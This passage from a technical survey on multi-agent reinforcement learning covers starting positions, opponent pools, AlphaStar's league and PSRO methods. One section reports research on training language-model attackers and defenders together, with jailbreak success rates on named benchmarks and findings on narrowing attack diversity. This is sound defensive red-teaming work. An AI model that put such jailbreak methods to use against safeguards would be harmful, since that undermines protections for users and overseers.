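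KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, one of the strangest only in the last few days of training. It also suggested three new moves in the main line. The best known human solution had Black winning by 3 points, whereas KataGo's line has White winning by 1 or 2. Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves. KataGo still evaluated some variations incorrectly, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to find the right move. A volunteer later trained a larger network on the problem for almost a year, and according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, researchers used this and related networks to refine the solution further.

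The run shows that a trainer can repair a specific weakness that remained after millions of ordinary games. It is unclear which part of the procedure was responsible, because the developers made only one run, in which they also shortened the period from which the network drew its training data and gave extra weight to surprising positions. They did not train a comparison network from the problem's initial position alone, so nobody knows whether the human variations were necessary. They also left open whether a more general method could fix KataGo's weakness in large fights.

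Hand-picked starting positions can address more than one problem. In 2023, KataGo's developers spent several months training a network only on 9×9 games that started from many different positions. Some came from a failed attempt to build an opening book, which had poor evaluations but covered a wide variety of openings, according to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*. Others were positions that the main networks had badly misjudged. Trainers can also start games from known exploits. Since December 2022, KataGo's main run has started games from hand-written positions based on an attack.

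### Wasted games and lost strength

A trainer who invents or edits positions may create some that no legal game could reach, and training on them takes time and network capacity away from reachable ones. An archive avoids this problem because its positions come from games or searches. It should store the moves that led to each position as well as the board, because two identical chess boards can differ in whether a player may still castle or in how often the position has occurred, and both can affect the result. Braun's program replays the earlier moves when it restarts a game.

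Decided positions are harder to filter out. Braun limits the search's value to exclude positions where one side seems to be winning easily, but this depends on the program's evaluation, which is least reliable in rare positions. If the program wrongly evaluates a position as lost, the filter removes the practice that would correct the error. A trainer could let a small share of such positions through or, in games with komi or something similar, adjust it to even out the position.

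Too much special training can also weaken ordinary play. KataGo's 9×9 network became one of the strongest on that board, but its developers warn that it can no longer evaluate positions on other board sizes. When Tsai and colleagues started 90% of games from the buffer instead of 50%, their Hex program improved quickly at first and then became unstable. The right share of ordinary starts depends on the method. One version of Go-Exploit did best in Connect Four without any guaranteed starts from the opening position, probably because its archive already contained plenty of early positions. Conversely, a small KataGo network that a volunteer seems to have tuned for matches against superhuman opponents may play poorly when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations, according to KataGo's developers. Trainers should therefore measure strength in ordinary games separately from strength in the special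 positions.

### Starting in the middle of a game with hidden information

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board, so a position with its history is a complete starting point. Trudeau and Bowling leave games with hidden information to future work. In poker, the bets and public cards do not determine which private cards the players hold, so the trainer must also choose a probability for every combination of hidden hands, and this choice can change which move is right.

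Suppose the pot contains 10 chips and the opponent bets another 10. The agent's hand beats a bluff but loses to anything else. If the opponent is bluffing with probability b, calling earns an average of

20b − 10(1 − b) = 30b − 10

chips, so the agent should call only if b is above one third. If the trainer deals the opponent's hand at random, half of the possible hands might be bluffs, and the agent learns that calling earns 5 chips. Against opponents who bluff with this bet only one time in five, the same call loses 4.

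In an off-path state, the probabilities of the opponent's hands can't be calculated from its policy. The calculation uses how often the policy makes this bet with each hand, and because it never makes the bet with any hand, the result is 0 divided by 0. Sequential equilibrium avoids this problem by assuming small mistakes, and a trainer likewise needs a model of how the mistake came about. That model could come from an older version of the opponent that still made the bet, or from records of people who made it. Forcing the bet equally often with every hand is also a model, but it gives the same probabilities as dealing the hands at random. The agent's own hand needs realistic probabilities too, because the opponent's best play later in the game depends on what the agent might be holding.

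## Training against pools and leagues of opponents

When an agent plays whole games against a different opponent, such as an old version of itself, the trainer does not have to choose starting positions or hidden hands, because the old version makes its bad bets with whichever hands it learned to bet. Playing against old versions also makes self-play agents less likely to cycle through strategies and forget how to beat earlier ones.

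### Cycles and checkpoint pools

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the problem. If an agent starts with rock and in each round of training learns the best response to its latest version, it will learn paper, then scissors, then rock again, and repeat this cycle forever. Each version beats the one before it, so the agent appears to improve constantly, but every version would lose all its games to the right reply. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, name such cycles as a major reason self-play can fail to reach an equilibrium.

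Fictitious self-play avoids the cycle by training against all earlier versions with equal probability. With rock and paper in the history, paper scores an average of 0.5 per game, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the agent stays with paper. Once the history contains a second paper, scissors does just as well, and the agent soon switches to it. Over time, each move's share of the history approaches one third, which is the equilibrium. But as with regret matching, only the average converges, so the last checkpoint may be easy to exploit if it is deployed alone.

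In a large game, the trainer approximates this by saving a checkpoint at intervals and drawing opponents from the resulting pool. This also keeps old mistakes in circulation. Suppose that player 2 in the Stop/Continue game plays half its games against a pool of 20 checkpoints, one of which continues half the time. Player 2 then gets to make its decision in at least

0.5 × 1/20 × 0.5 = 1.25%

of games, even after the current player 1 has stopped continuing altogether.

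### Prioritized sampling

An agent soon beats most old checkpoints almost every time, and further games against them do little to make it stronger. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore chose opponents according to the agent's results against them. They used this method to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and cannot see most of what the other side is doing. If the agent wins a share x(B) of its games against stored opponent B, then

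probability of playing B = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)), summed over all stored opponents C.

The default choice, f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, favours opponents that beat the agent, and does so more strongly the larger p is. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. An agent with three stored opponents might divide its games like this:

| Sampling rule | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | Opponent it beats 50% of the time | Opponent it beats 20% of the time |
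|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The default matters most when a single opponent has found a rare but effective strategy. Suppose the agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 stored opponents but only 10% against one more. With equal sampling, that last opponent gets 1% of the games, and the agent can keep losing to it while barely lowering its average win rate. With (1 − x)² weighting, that opponent gets 45% of the games.

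But favouring strong opponents gives an agent less practice in exploiting opponents' mistakes. In the Stop/Continue game, a checkpoint that always continues loses every game, so it gets a weight of 0 and is never sampled, although it is the opponent player 2 most needs to practise against. Prioritized sampling therefore protects an agent better against losses than against missed gains. To address both, a trainer can reserve a small share of games for opponents sampled with equal probability.

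### AlphaStar's league

Past versions of an agent contain only the strategies found during its own training. Vinyals and colleagues added exploiters, agents trained only to beat a particular agent or population and so expose its weaknesses. All the agents started from networks trained to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. They then improved by reinforcement learning and regularly added frozen copies of themselves to a shared pool, the league.

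| Role | Opponents | When it adds a copy to the league | When it restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play; 50% prioritized sampling from the whole league; 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with their past versions as easier practice | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
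| League exploiter | Prioritized sampling from the whole league | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. An exploiter only has to expose a weakness, so its strategy can be easy to beat once the opponent has encountered it. Restarting exploiters encourages them to find new strategies instead of refining an old one.

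The full league had three main agents, one for each playable race, plus three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each agent trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, and the run created almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

Vinyals and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on one map with one race. Without exploiters, they compared four ways of choosing opponents. They measured strength as an Elo rating against a separate set of test agents, and forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

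| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play was rated almost as high as the mixture, but on average it lost more than half its games to the past opponent it did worst against. Agents trained against pools without self-play avoided forgetting but learned much more slowly. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

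Much of the variety came from human data. An agent trained without it reached a rating of only 149. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground units gets worse when it first builds aircraft and uses them badly, and that random exploration is very unlikely to find the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft useful. During reinforcement learning, the main agents therefore also received rewards for following strategies sampled from human games, which raised the rating from 1,400 to 1,540.

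The evidence on unfamiliar opponents is more limited. The main agents improved steadily against held-out agents that followed specific human strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. But the ranked games were anonymous, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

The main exploiters' results got worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, instead conclude that the exploiters could rarely catch up and that their computing power would have been better used elsewhere. Both may be right. Either a weak exploiter or a robust main agent would give the exploiter a low win rate, and telling these explanations apart requires giving the exploiter much more training.

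### Copying the league on a smaller budget

Han and colleagues, at Tencent, ran into this problem when they reproduced AlphaStar's method for one race. They used 144 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores, but their system generated game data at 1/73 and trained on it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of units.

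At this speed, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days between restarts to train for as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters did. With fewer training steps, exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never restarted, and they fell further behind as it improved. They also began weaker, because their imitation network played worse than AlphaStar's.

Han and colleagues changed where exploiters start and when they restart. They trained six additional imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from those. They also let an exploiter continue from a stored predecessor at the end of a training period, provided that the predecessor wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent and no other exploiter has continued from it. If several predecessors qualify, the exploiter continues from the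 one with the win rate closest to 50%. If none qualify, it restarts from its imitation network. Always continuing from the strongest predecessor worked less well in trials. It could add several strong exploiters with similar strategies to the league, which caused abrupt changes in the main agent's value estimates.

In week-long comparisons with a direct copy of AlphaStar's league, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units and the main agent was stronger. After a full run of 57 days, the program won 35 of 36 games against four human players ranked Master or Grandmaster. The full run also used hand-written rules for some critical situations and, in the last 15 days, a method that stabilised learning and greatly sped up improvement, so this result can't be attributed to the exploiters alone.

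### Does a larger pool make an agent more robust?

Czempin and Gleave varied the number of opponents in two simple games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The protected agent trained against n opponents, which differed only in their random initial weights and kept learning alongside it. Each agent and opponent trained for 25 million steps. Czempin and Gleave then froze the agent and counted how many steps a new attacker needed to outperform it.

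In Laser Tag, attackers needed on average fewer than 15 million steps to outperform agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform agents trained with 80 opponents. The number of steps rose noisily across pools of 20, 40 and 60 opponents, with smaller gains at larger sizes. Training 80 opponents and the agent takes 81 times as many steps as training the agent alone. The pools only delayed the attackers, which eventually outperformed the protected agents on average when they kept training for up to 50 million steps. Against self-play agents, the attackers' average results got worse after 20 million steps, apparently because their training was unstable.

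In Simple Push, two opponents protected the aggressor about as well as 16 did, and attackers needed at least as many training steps as the agent. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents required depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many states it has. The weakness may also have been unusually easy to fix. Attackers had succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave let the players exchange symbols that had no effect on the game, and an agent may need little variety among its opponents to learn to ignore them.

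*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* seems to point the other way. In this four-player card game, agents that trained against their current policy beat agents that trained against a pool of up to 20 checkpoints. The table shows win rates against three fixed programs, where an average player would win 25%:

| Learning method and training opponents | Random player | Greedy player | Stronger rule-based player |
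|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Policy gradient, checkpoint pool | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Learned action values, current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Learned action values, checkpoint pool | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |

The study attributes the difference to the short training run of 320,000 games per agent, done on a laptop. Old checkpoints make mistakes that the agent has already learned to exploit, so games against them take time away from fixing its current weaknesses. A simpler possible explanation is that games with checkpoints gave the agent fewer examples per game. In self-play, it learned from the decisions of all four players, but in games with checkpoints it learned only from the seats that the current policy controlled.

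Each result comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games. For the policy gradient agents, gaps of one to three percentage points could easily be due to chance, although all six comparisons favour the current policy. The tests used only fixed opponents, so they do not measure exploitability. They give some evidence about missed gains, since the checkpoint pool did not make agents better at taking advantage of a random player's mistakes.

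The two studies are compatible. Czempin and Gleave show that a large pool, which takes a lot of compute to train, can make an agent harder to attack, whereas the Big 2 results suggest that a pool may not raise average performance when training is short. In the StarCraft experiments, mixing in past versions added little strength but greatly reduced forgetting.

### Pools of programs written by language models

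A language model can propose a completely different strategy in one step, whereas reinforcement learning would need many small changes to reach it. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) have a language model write each player as a computer program. Their most successful method keeps an archive of programs for each side. The prompt contains two opposing programs, their result and some similar programs, and the model writes a new program meant to be interestingly different. If the new program is novel, it is added to the archive. Otherwise, it replaces the most similar program in the archive if it performs better.

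They tested this in a chase between a fast car that turns slowly and a slower but more agile evader. The archive method had the best combined score for variety and quality, but more variety in the pool did not clearly produce a stronger best player. Simply asking the model to improve the latest program produced the highest-rated evader, and the differences between the methods' best programs were not statistically significant.

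*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Programs that evolved against a single opponent between them beat or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each one alone beat only about 28%. When every new program had to fight all earlier champions at once, they gradually became better all-round players. Independent runs also became more alike, so a trainer cannot count on repeated runs to produce new kinds of opponents. Kumar and colleagues point out that each newcomer has less influence as the pool grows, because it is one opponent among many.

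### Training attackers and defenders together

Developers also use this kind of training to make language models safer. An attacker model writes requests that try to get harmful answers from a defender model, and the defender learns to resist them while still helping with harmless requests. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained both at the same time. On three sets of test attacks, the success rates against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were:

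| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Trained with an attacker that did not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Trained with an attacker that kept learning | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

These attacks were fixed in advance. Three automated methods that adapt their attacks to the defender succeeded 45–62% of the time before training and still succeeded 7–25% of the time afterwards. The 25% came from a method whose attacks are unreadable text, which the attacker did not produce in training. Attack success rates also don't measure lost usefulness. The same training made a Llama model safer but reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered from 98.8% to 69.9%.

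*GPT-Red* (2026) describes training one attacker alongside diverse defenders. The defenders improved fastest and became most robust when the attacker kept learning, and training against several defenders made the attacks more varied than training against one.

In a password-guarding game, Dharna and colleagues found that new defenders stopped 18 previously successful attackers within ten iterations, even with a version of the method that received no feedback on results. The attackers did not change, so this shows only that the defenders fixed known weaknesses.

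### Choosing the settings and noticing when a pool fails

Frozen opponents take few resources to keep, whereas every opponent that is still learning needs its own training. AlphaStar's league had 12 learning agents and hundreds of frozen ones. A trainer with a limited budget can therefore store many checkpoints, including early ones that still make mistakes, and add learning opponents only while they keep making new attacks harder.

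There is no universal best share of self-play. The full AlphaStar league used at least 35% for its main agents and TStarBot-X used 25%, while AlphaStar's smaller experiments used 50%. A short run probably needs more self-play than a long one, since the agent must become competent before robustness matters much. Restarting exploiters makes sense if they can become competitive again within one training period. Otherwise, they should continue from earlier exploiters or start from several different networks.

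When exploiters stop winning, the trainer should check whether an exploiter given several times the usual training still fails, and how many different strategies the league's agents use. In TStarBot-X's first league, the agent kept getting stronger, so the narrow range of strategies was a clearer warning than its strength.

A pool can also contain many opponents that play alike, even if they come from different random seeds or their programs look different. To find them, the trainer can compare opponents' results against every other player and the states they lead the agent into. If two opponents are nearly the same on both measures, the second adds little. Policy-space response oracles use a table of results between players to decide which opponents to train against.

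Success rates can hide this narrowing. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs. After 12 rounds, the variety of the attacks fell to 61–63% of the untrained attacker's, while their success rate kept rising. The drop had not yet met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity at rounds 4 and 8, so an early check would have missed it. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender delays the narrowing, but by iteration 24 the attacks were about as narrow as without the updates. Trainers should therefore measure variety throughout training and keep some early attackers in the pool, so the defender still faces attacks that the latest attacker no longer uses.

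## Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a training method that treats the table of results between policies in a pool as a game, called the meta-game. The solution to the meta-game determines which mixture of stored policies the next policy trains against. AlphaStar's league follows a similar loop but picks opponents by win rate.

### From double oracle to PSRO

PSRO grew out of the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. The algorithm works like this:

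1. Each player starts with a few strategies, often just one.
2. The algorithm records the average payoff for every pair of stored strategies. This table is the meta-game.
3. It finds an equilibrium of the meta-game, which gives each player a mixture of its stored strategies.
4. It finds each player's best response to the other's mixture, choosing from all strategies in the full game.
5. If neither response earns more than the current mixture, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the responses and goes back to step 2.

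When the algorithm stops, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. It always stops in a finite game, because every round except the last adds a new strategy for at least one player.

In rock-paper-scissors, with a point for a win, two players who both start with rock need three rounds:

| Round | Stored moves | Solution of the meta-game | Best response | Gain from responding |
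|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock and every other pairing is a draw, so the solution uses only paper. Double oracle still has rock and paper in its strategy set when it adds scissors, so it finds the equilibrium instead of cycling as an agent that trains only against its latest version does.

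*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) adapted this to games too large for exact calculation. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), estimates the payoffs by playing games and trains the responses by reinforcement learning. In each training game, the learner faces one fixed policy drawn from the other player's mixture.

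PSRO also allows any rule, called a meta-strategy solver, for choosing the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest stored policy produces the endless cycle, and weighting all stored policies equally produces fictitious self-play.

### What the responses leave untrained

Each response trains only in the states that it and the current mixture of opponent policies reach. Lanctot and colleagues start from a policy that moves at random, so the first responses encounter every kind of mistake. Later responses may not, and what the first ones learned can be lost if the solution to the meta-game gives them no weight.

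The Stop/Continue game shows how. Suppose both players start with a random policy. Player 1's best response is to stop. Player 2's is to take 5, because a random player 1 continues half the time. The meta-game then contains these payoffs to player 1:

| | Player 2 chooses at random | Player 2 takes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses at random | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Player 1 stops | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 should stop. Both of player 2's policies then earn 0, so the solver may return either one or any mixture of them. No further response earns more, so PSRO ends. The trainer could therefore deploy a player 2 that takes 1 with probability one half, even though its population already contains a better policy. If the populations had started with Stop and a player 2 that takes 1, PSRO would have ended in the first round without trying 5.

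PSRO repairs mistakes that an opponent can profit from. In the changed game, where player 2 may pay 5 after Continue, a player 1 that responds to this mistake will choose Continue, so player 2's next response gets plenty of practice after that move. In a two-player zero-sum game, convergence therefore prevents average losses, but a player can still miss gains.

Lanctot and colleagues point out that responses to equilibrium mixtures cannot generalise to parts of a zero-sum game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. In games with more players or partly shared interests, the responses also overfit to one equilibrium. As a compromise, their solvers give every stored policy a probability of at least γ divided by the number of policies.

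With γ = 0.2, player 1's random policy is used in at least 10% of the example's games, so player 1 continues in at least 5%. Always taking 5 then earns player 2 at least 0.1 more per game than choosing at random, and the solver gives it the highest probability allowed, 90%. This tremble is over whole policies, so it covers only the mistakes that some stored policy makes. It also weakens as the population grows. With 50 policies, the random one is guaranteed only 0.4% of games.

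### How many rounds PSRO can need

*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game on which PSRO is inefficient. Player 1 chooses one of two games of rock-paper-scissors, both players see the choice, and then they move simultaneously. Player 1 has six pure (non-random) strategies, one for each combination of game and move. Player 2 has nine, because each strategy must specify a move for both games. In 150 trials with exact best responses and random starting populations, PSRO added all six of player 1's strategies every time and all nine of player 2's 122 times.

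Player 2 would have needed only three strategies, one for each move, with the same move played in both games and each strategy chosen with equal probability. PSRO needed more, partly because of untrained states. When player 1's current mixture uses only the first game, player 2's response can include any move in the second without changing its payoff. Player 1 can then profit by switching to the second game, and player 2 has to respond again. With 20 games to choose from instead of two, player 2 would have 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) pure strategies.

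Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in some games the algorithm has to go through a large number of strategies. This does not follow just from the game having many strategies. In their simplest construction, two players each pick a number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick n − 1.

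Suppose the highest number stored so far is 7. Picking 8 beats every stored number and earns the bonus against 7. Picking 500 also beats them all but earns no bonus, so it is never the best response. The highest stored number therefore rises by at most one per round. Zhang and Sandholm turn this into a game in which the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. With 20 digits there are about a million numbers, but the game needs only a few dozen states. From random starting numbers, double oracle needs at least about 350,000 rounds on average.

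The result is weaker for other kinds of games. If the players can see everything, the proof also requires the algorithm to pick the least helpful response whenever several are equally good. For zero-sum games written out as a tree, the proof requires the worst possible starting strategies, meta-game solutions and responses, and it fails if the algorithm adds only responses that gain at least some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough, even in games too large to enumerate.

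### Four ways to speed it up

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) lets a player combine stored strategies within a game, whereas in PSRO the player picks one at the start and keeps it. At each information set, XDO allows every action that any of the player's stored strategies would play there. It solves this restricted game, for example with counterfactual regret minimisation, and then adds best responses to the solution, as PSRO does. In the double rock-paper-scissors game, player 2 can play any mixture of moves in each game once its stored strategies together include all three moves in each.

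Every XDO round except the last adds at least one new action, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of information sets, counting the endpoints. In Leduc hold'em, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO after 150, but each round takes more work because the restricted game can grow as large as the full one. McAleer and colleagues fill in arbitrary actions outside the restricted game, so XDO's guarantee of an approximate equilibrium leaves play there as unconstrained as in PSRO.

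*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem, which is that PSRO can become more exploitable from one round to the next. In the paper's example, strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by one point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by two points, and all other pairings are draws. If both players start with strategy 1, each can gain 1 point by switching to strategy 2, so the total exploitability is 2. In the next round, the meta-game solution uses only strategy 2. Each player can then gain 2 points by switching to strategy 3, so the total rises to 4.

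The exact version of Anytime PSRO chooses the mixture of stored strategies that does best against an opponent free to use any strategy. Here it plays strategy 1 two thirds of the time and strategy 2 one third, which lowers the total to 4/3. The old mixture remains available as the population grows, so exploitability never rises. The exact version also reaches an equilibrium in at most as many rounds as the game has pure strategies.

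The version of Anytime PSRO for large games keeps training one learned opponent while the mixture of policies adjusts to it. This version doesn't guarantee that exploitability won't rise, but it rarely rose in experiments. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO needed about five million games to return to the exploitability of its random starting point, and Anytime PSRO was less exploitable throughout.

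Both methods still add only pure responses. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends Anytime PSRO by also adding a mixed policy each round. It trains a second new policy against the opponent's response while that response is changing, then adds this policy's average over the round to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a single policy that mixes the three moves equally would complete the population. In the first rounds of most tests, exploitability fell much faster than with Anytime PSRO, without extra training games. But the average is not guaranteed to be useful, and exploitability tends to level off at a higher value. McAleer and colleagues therefore switch to Anytime PSRO after some rounds, though they have no principled rule for choosing when.

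Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trace slow progress to solvers that use only the payoffs in the meta-game. For any such solver and any N, they construct a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Their method, Global PSRO, compares several possible additions before it commits to one. In each round it

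- forms several mixtures of the stored policies, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random;
- trains a response to each mixture, using one network that takes the mixture as an input;
- estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if it added that response;
- adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make the estimate.

With exact responses, Global PSRO reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds whenever the ordinary solver does, provided that it breaks ties in favour of that solver's response. Zhang and colleagues have no general limit on the number of rounds. They compared methods on 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, with equal numbers of training steps. The table shows the estimated exploitability of the best mixture each population could form:

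| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO, equilibrium of the meta-game | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |

Projected replicator dynamics, a solver from the original PSRO paper, keeps a minimum probability for every policy. It did worst here, so covering old mistakes may slow progress towards an equilibrium, although this solver also updates the mixture differently from the others. In Kuhn poker, a much smaller game, ordinary PSRO with the meta-game's equilibrium did slightly better than Global PSRO.

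All four methods aim for low exploitability. In the Stop/Continue game, none of them guarantees that player 2 takes 5.

### Subgame perfect solutions of the meta-game

In a meta-game in table form, each player makes only one decision, choosing a policy at the start. The game has no smaller subgames, so subgame perfection cannot rule out any equilibria. Tree-exploiting PSRO instead models the game as a simplified tree. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) find a subgame perfect equilibrium of this tree in each round. They solve the smallest subgames first and keep those solutions fixed while solving the larger subgames that contain them.

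The actions in the tree are learned policies. A player that chooses "policy 7" follows it in the full game until it reaches its next information set in the tree. After each round, the program trains a best response to the tree's solution and adds it as a new action at M information sets per player. Adding each new response at every information set would have produced a tree with 3,000 to 4,000 information sets after five rounds.

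Refining the solution matters because a response learns from how the other player answers its unusual moves. Suppose a bargainer with an outside offer worth 3 threatens to walk away from any deal worth less than 9. This threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium if the other side always gives in, and a response trained against the bargainer learns to give in too. But at the last opportunity, it is irrational for the bargainer to turn down a deal worth 5 and get 3. In a subgame perfect equilibrium the bargainer accepts that deal, so the response can learn to offer less than 9.

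Konicki and colleagues tested the method on a bargaining game of this kind. Two players divide a few items of three types, which are worth a total of 10 to each player but have different individual values. Each player also has a private outside offer, which it receives if the negotiation fails. For up to five rounds, the players take turns to accept the last proposal, walk away or propose a new split. With a proposal, a player may also reveal whether its outside offer is worth more than 5. Each round of delay reduces the payoff by 1%.

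Regret here is the total amount that the players could gain by switching to best responses in the full game. With M at 4 or 8, regret approached zero faster when the responses trained against subgame perfect equilibria than when they trained against ordinary Nash equilibria. With 25 runs per setting, the difference was significant in three of the four comparisons at these values of M (p = 0.007, 0.006 and 0.021), but it was less consistent at other values. Training against subgame perfect equilibria also did better on a three-round variant of Goofspiel in which the players' interests partly overlap.

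This is evidence about speed of convergence. Regret at the start of the game is not affected by irrational play in states that nobody profits from reaching. Konicki and colleagues also measured the worst regret in any subgame, which is affected by such play. The refined solutions made it roughly a thousand times lower in bargaining and ten times lower in the Goofspiel variant. But they measured it only inside the simplified tree, and did not test how well the learned policies continued after forced deviations in the full game.

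One reason to expect a gap between the two is that the best response trains from the start of the game, so it gets little practice in states that it and the tree's solution avoid. The rule for choosing where to add the best response to the tree does not make up for this. The program multiplies the improvement at each information set by the probability of reaching it, then picks information sets by a softmax over these gains. An improvement of 4 points at an information set the solution never reaches has a gain of 0, so it gets almost the same weight as an improvement of 0.1 at one the solution always reaches (1 against 1.11). Off-path information sets therefore receive new policies, but how much those policies would help does not affect which sets are picked.

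### Adding beliefs

Subgame perfection places few constraints on decisions made while a bargainer's outside offer is hidden, because few subgames start there. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is weaker than sequential equilibrium, also constrains these decisions because it takes players' beliefs into account.

The 2026 method by Konicki and colleagues makes two changes to counterfactual regret minimisation. One of them is that it stops weighting regrets and the average strategy by how likely play is to reach an information set, so learning at rarely reached sets no longer lags behind.

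The second change is that the program updates beliefs after every iteration. It uses Bayes' rule at information sets that the current strategies reach. Elsewhere it ranks the possible histories by plausibility. A history becomes less plausible when a player takes an action that its strategy gives probability zero, and otherwise stays as plausible as it was. The program then divides its belief equally among the most plausible histories. For example, if an opponent makes a bet it would never make with any hand, and all hands are equally plausible, the player treats them as equally likely. This can be the wrong model of a real opponent, as can dealing the opponent's hand at random.

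Konicki and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, regret at every information set shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T iterations. For other two-player games they have only experiments. They ran the method on about 2,000 game trees from another Goofspiel variant in which the prizes are hidden. After 500 iterations, the regret at the worst information set averaged about 0.01, in games with payoffs in the tens. The method took longer than ordinary counterfactual regret minimisation, but usually less than ten times as long.

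This measures play after deviations, but only inside the simplified trees and relative to the method's own beliefs. When Konicki and colleagues used the method inside tree-exploiting PSRO, they again measured how fast regret in the full game fell. In bargaining, neither perfect Bayesian nor Nash equilibria did clearly better. In the Goofspiel variant with visible prizes, where player 2 cannot see player 1's current move, perfect Bayesian equilibria mostly did better. The researchers suggest that beliefs help more in this game because its trees contain more information sets with several nodes. In the bargaining trees, many nodes are alone in their information sets.

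Even if the tree is solved perfectly, the players can only choose among stored policies. If player 2's only stored policy takes 1, no refinement will make player 2 take 5.

### Choosing the solver, response budget and stopping rule

Global PSRO has achieved the lowest exploitability so far in large two-player zero-sum games, and Anytime PSRO is a simpler choice for a run that may have to end early. In a small game, the meta-game's equilibrium is good enough. XDO suits games in which good play randomises at many decisions but uses few actions at each. If a game has more than two players or partly shared interests, solving for a single equilibrium risks overfitting to it, so a solver that keeps every policy in use is safer.

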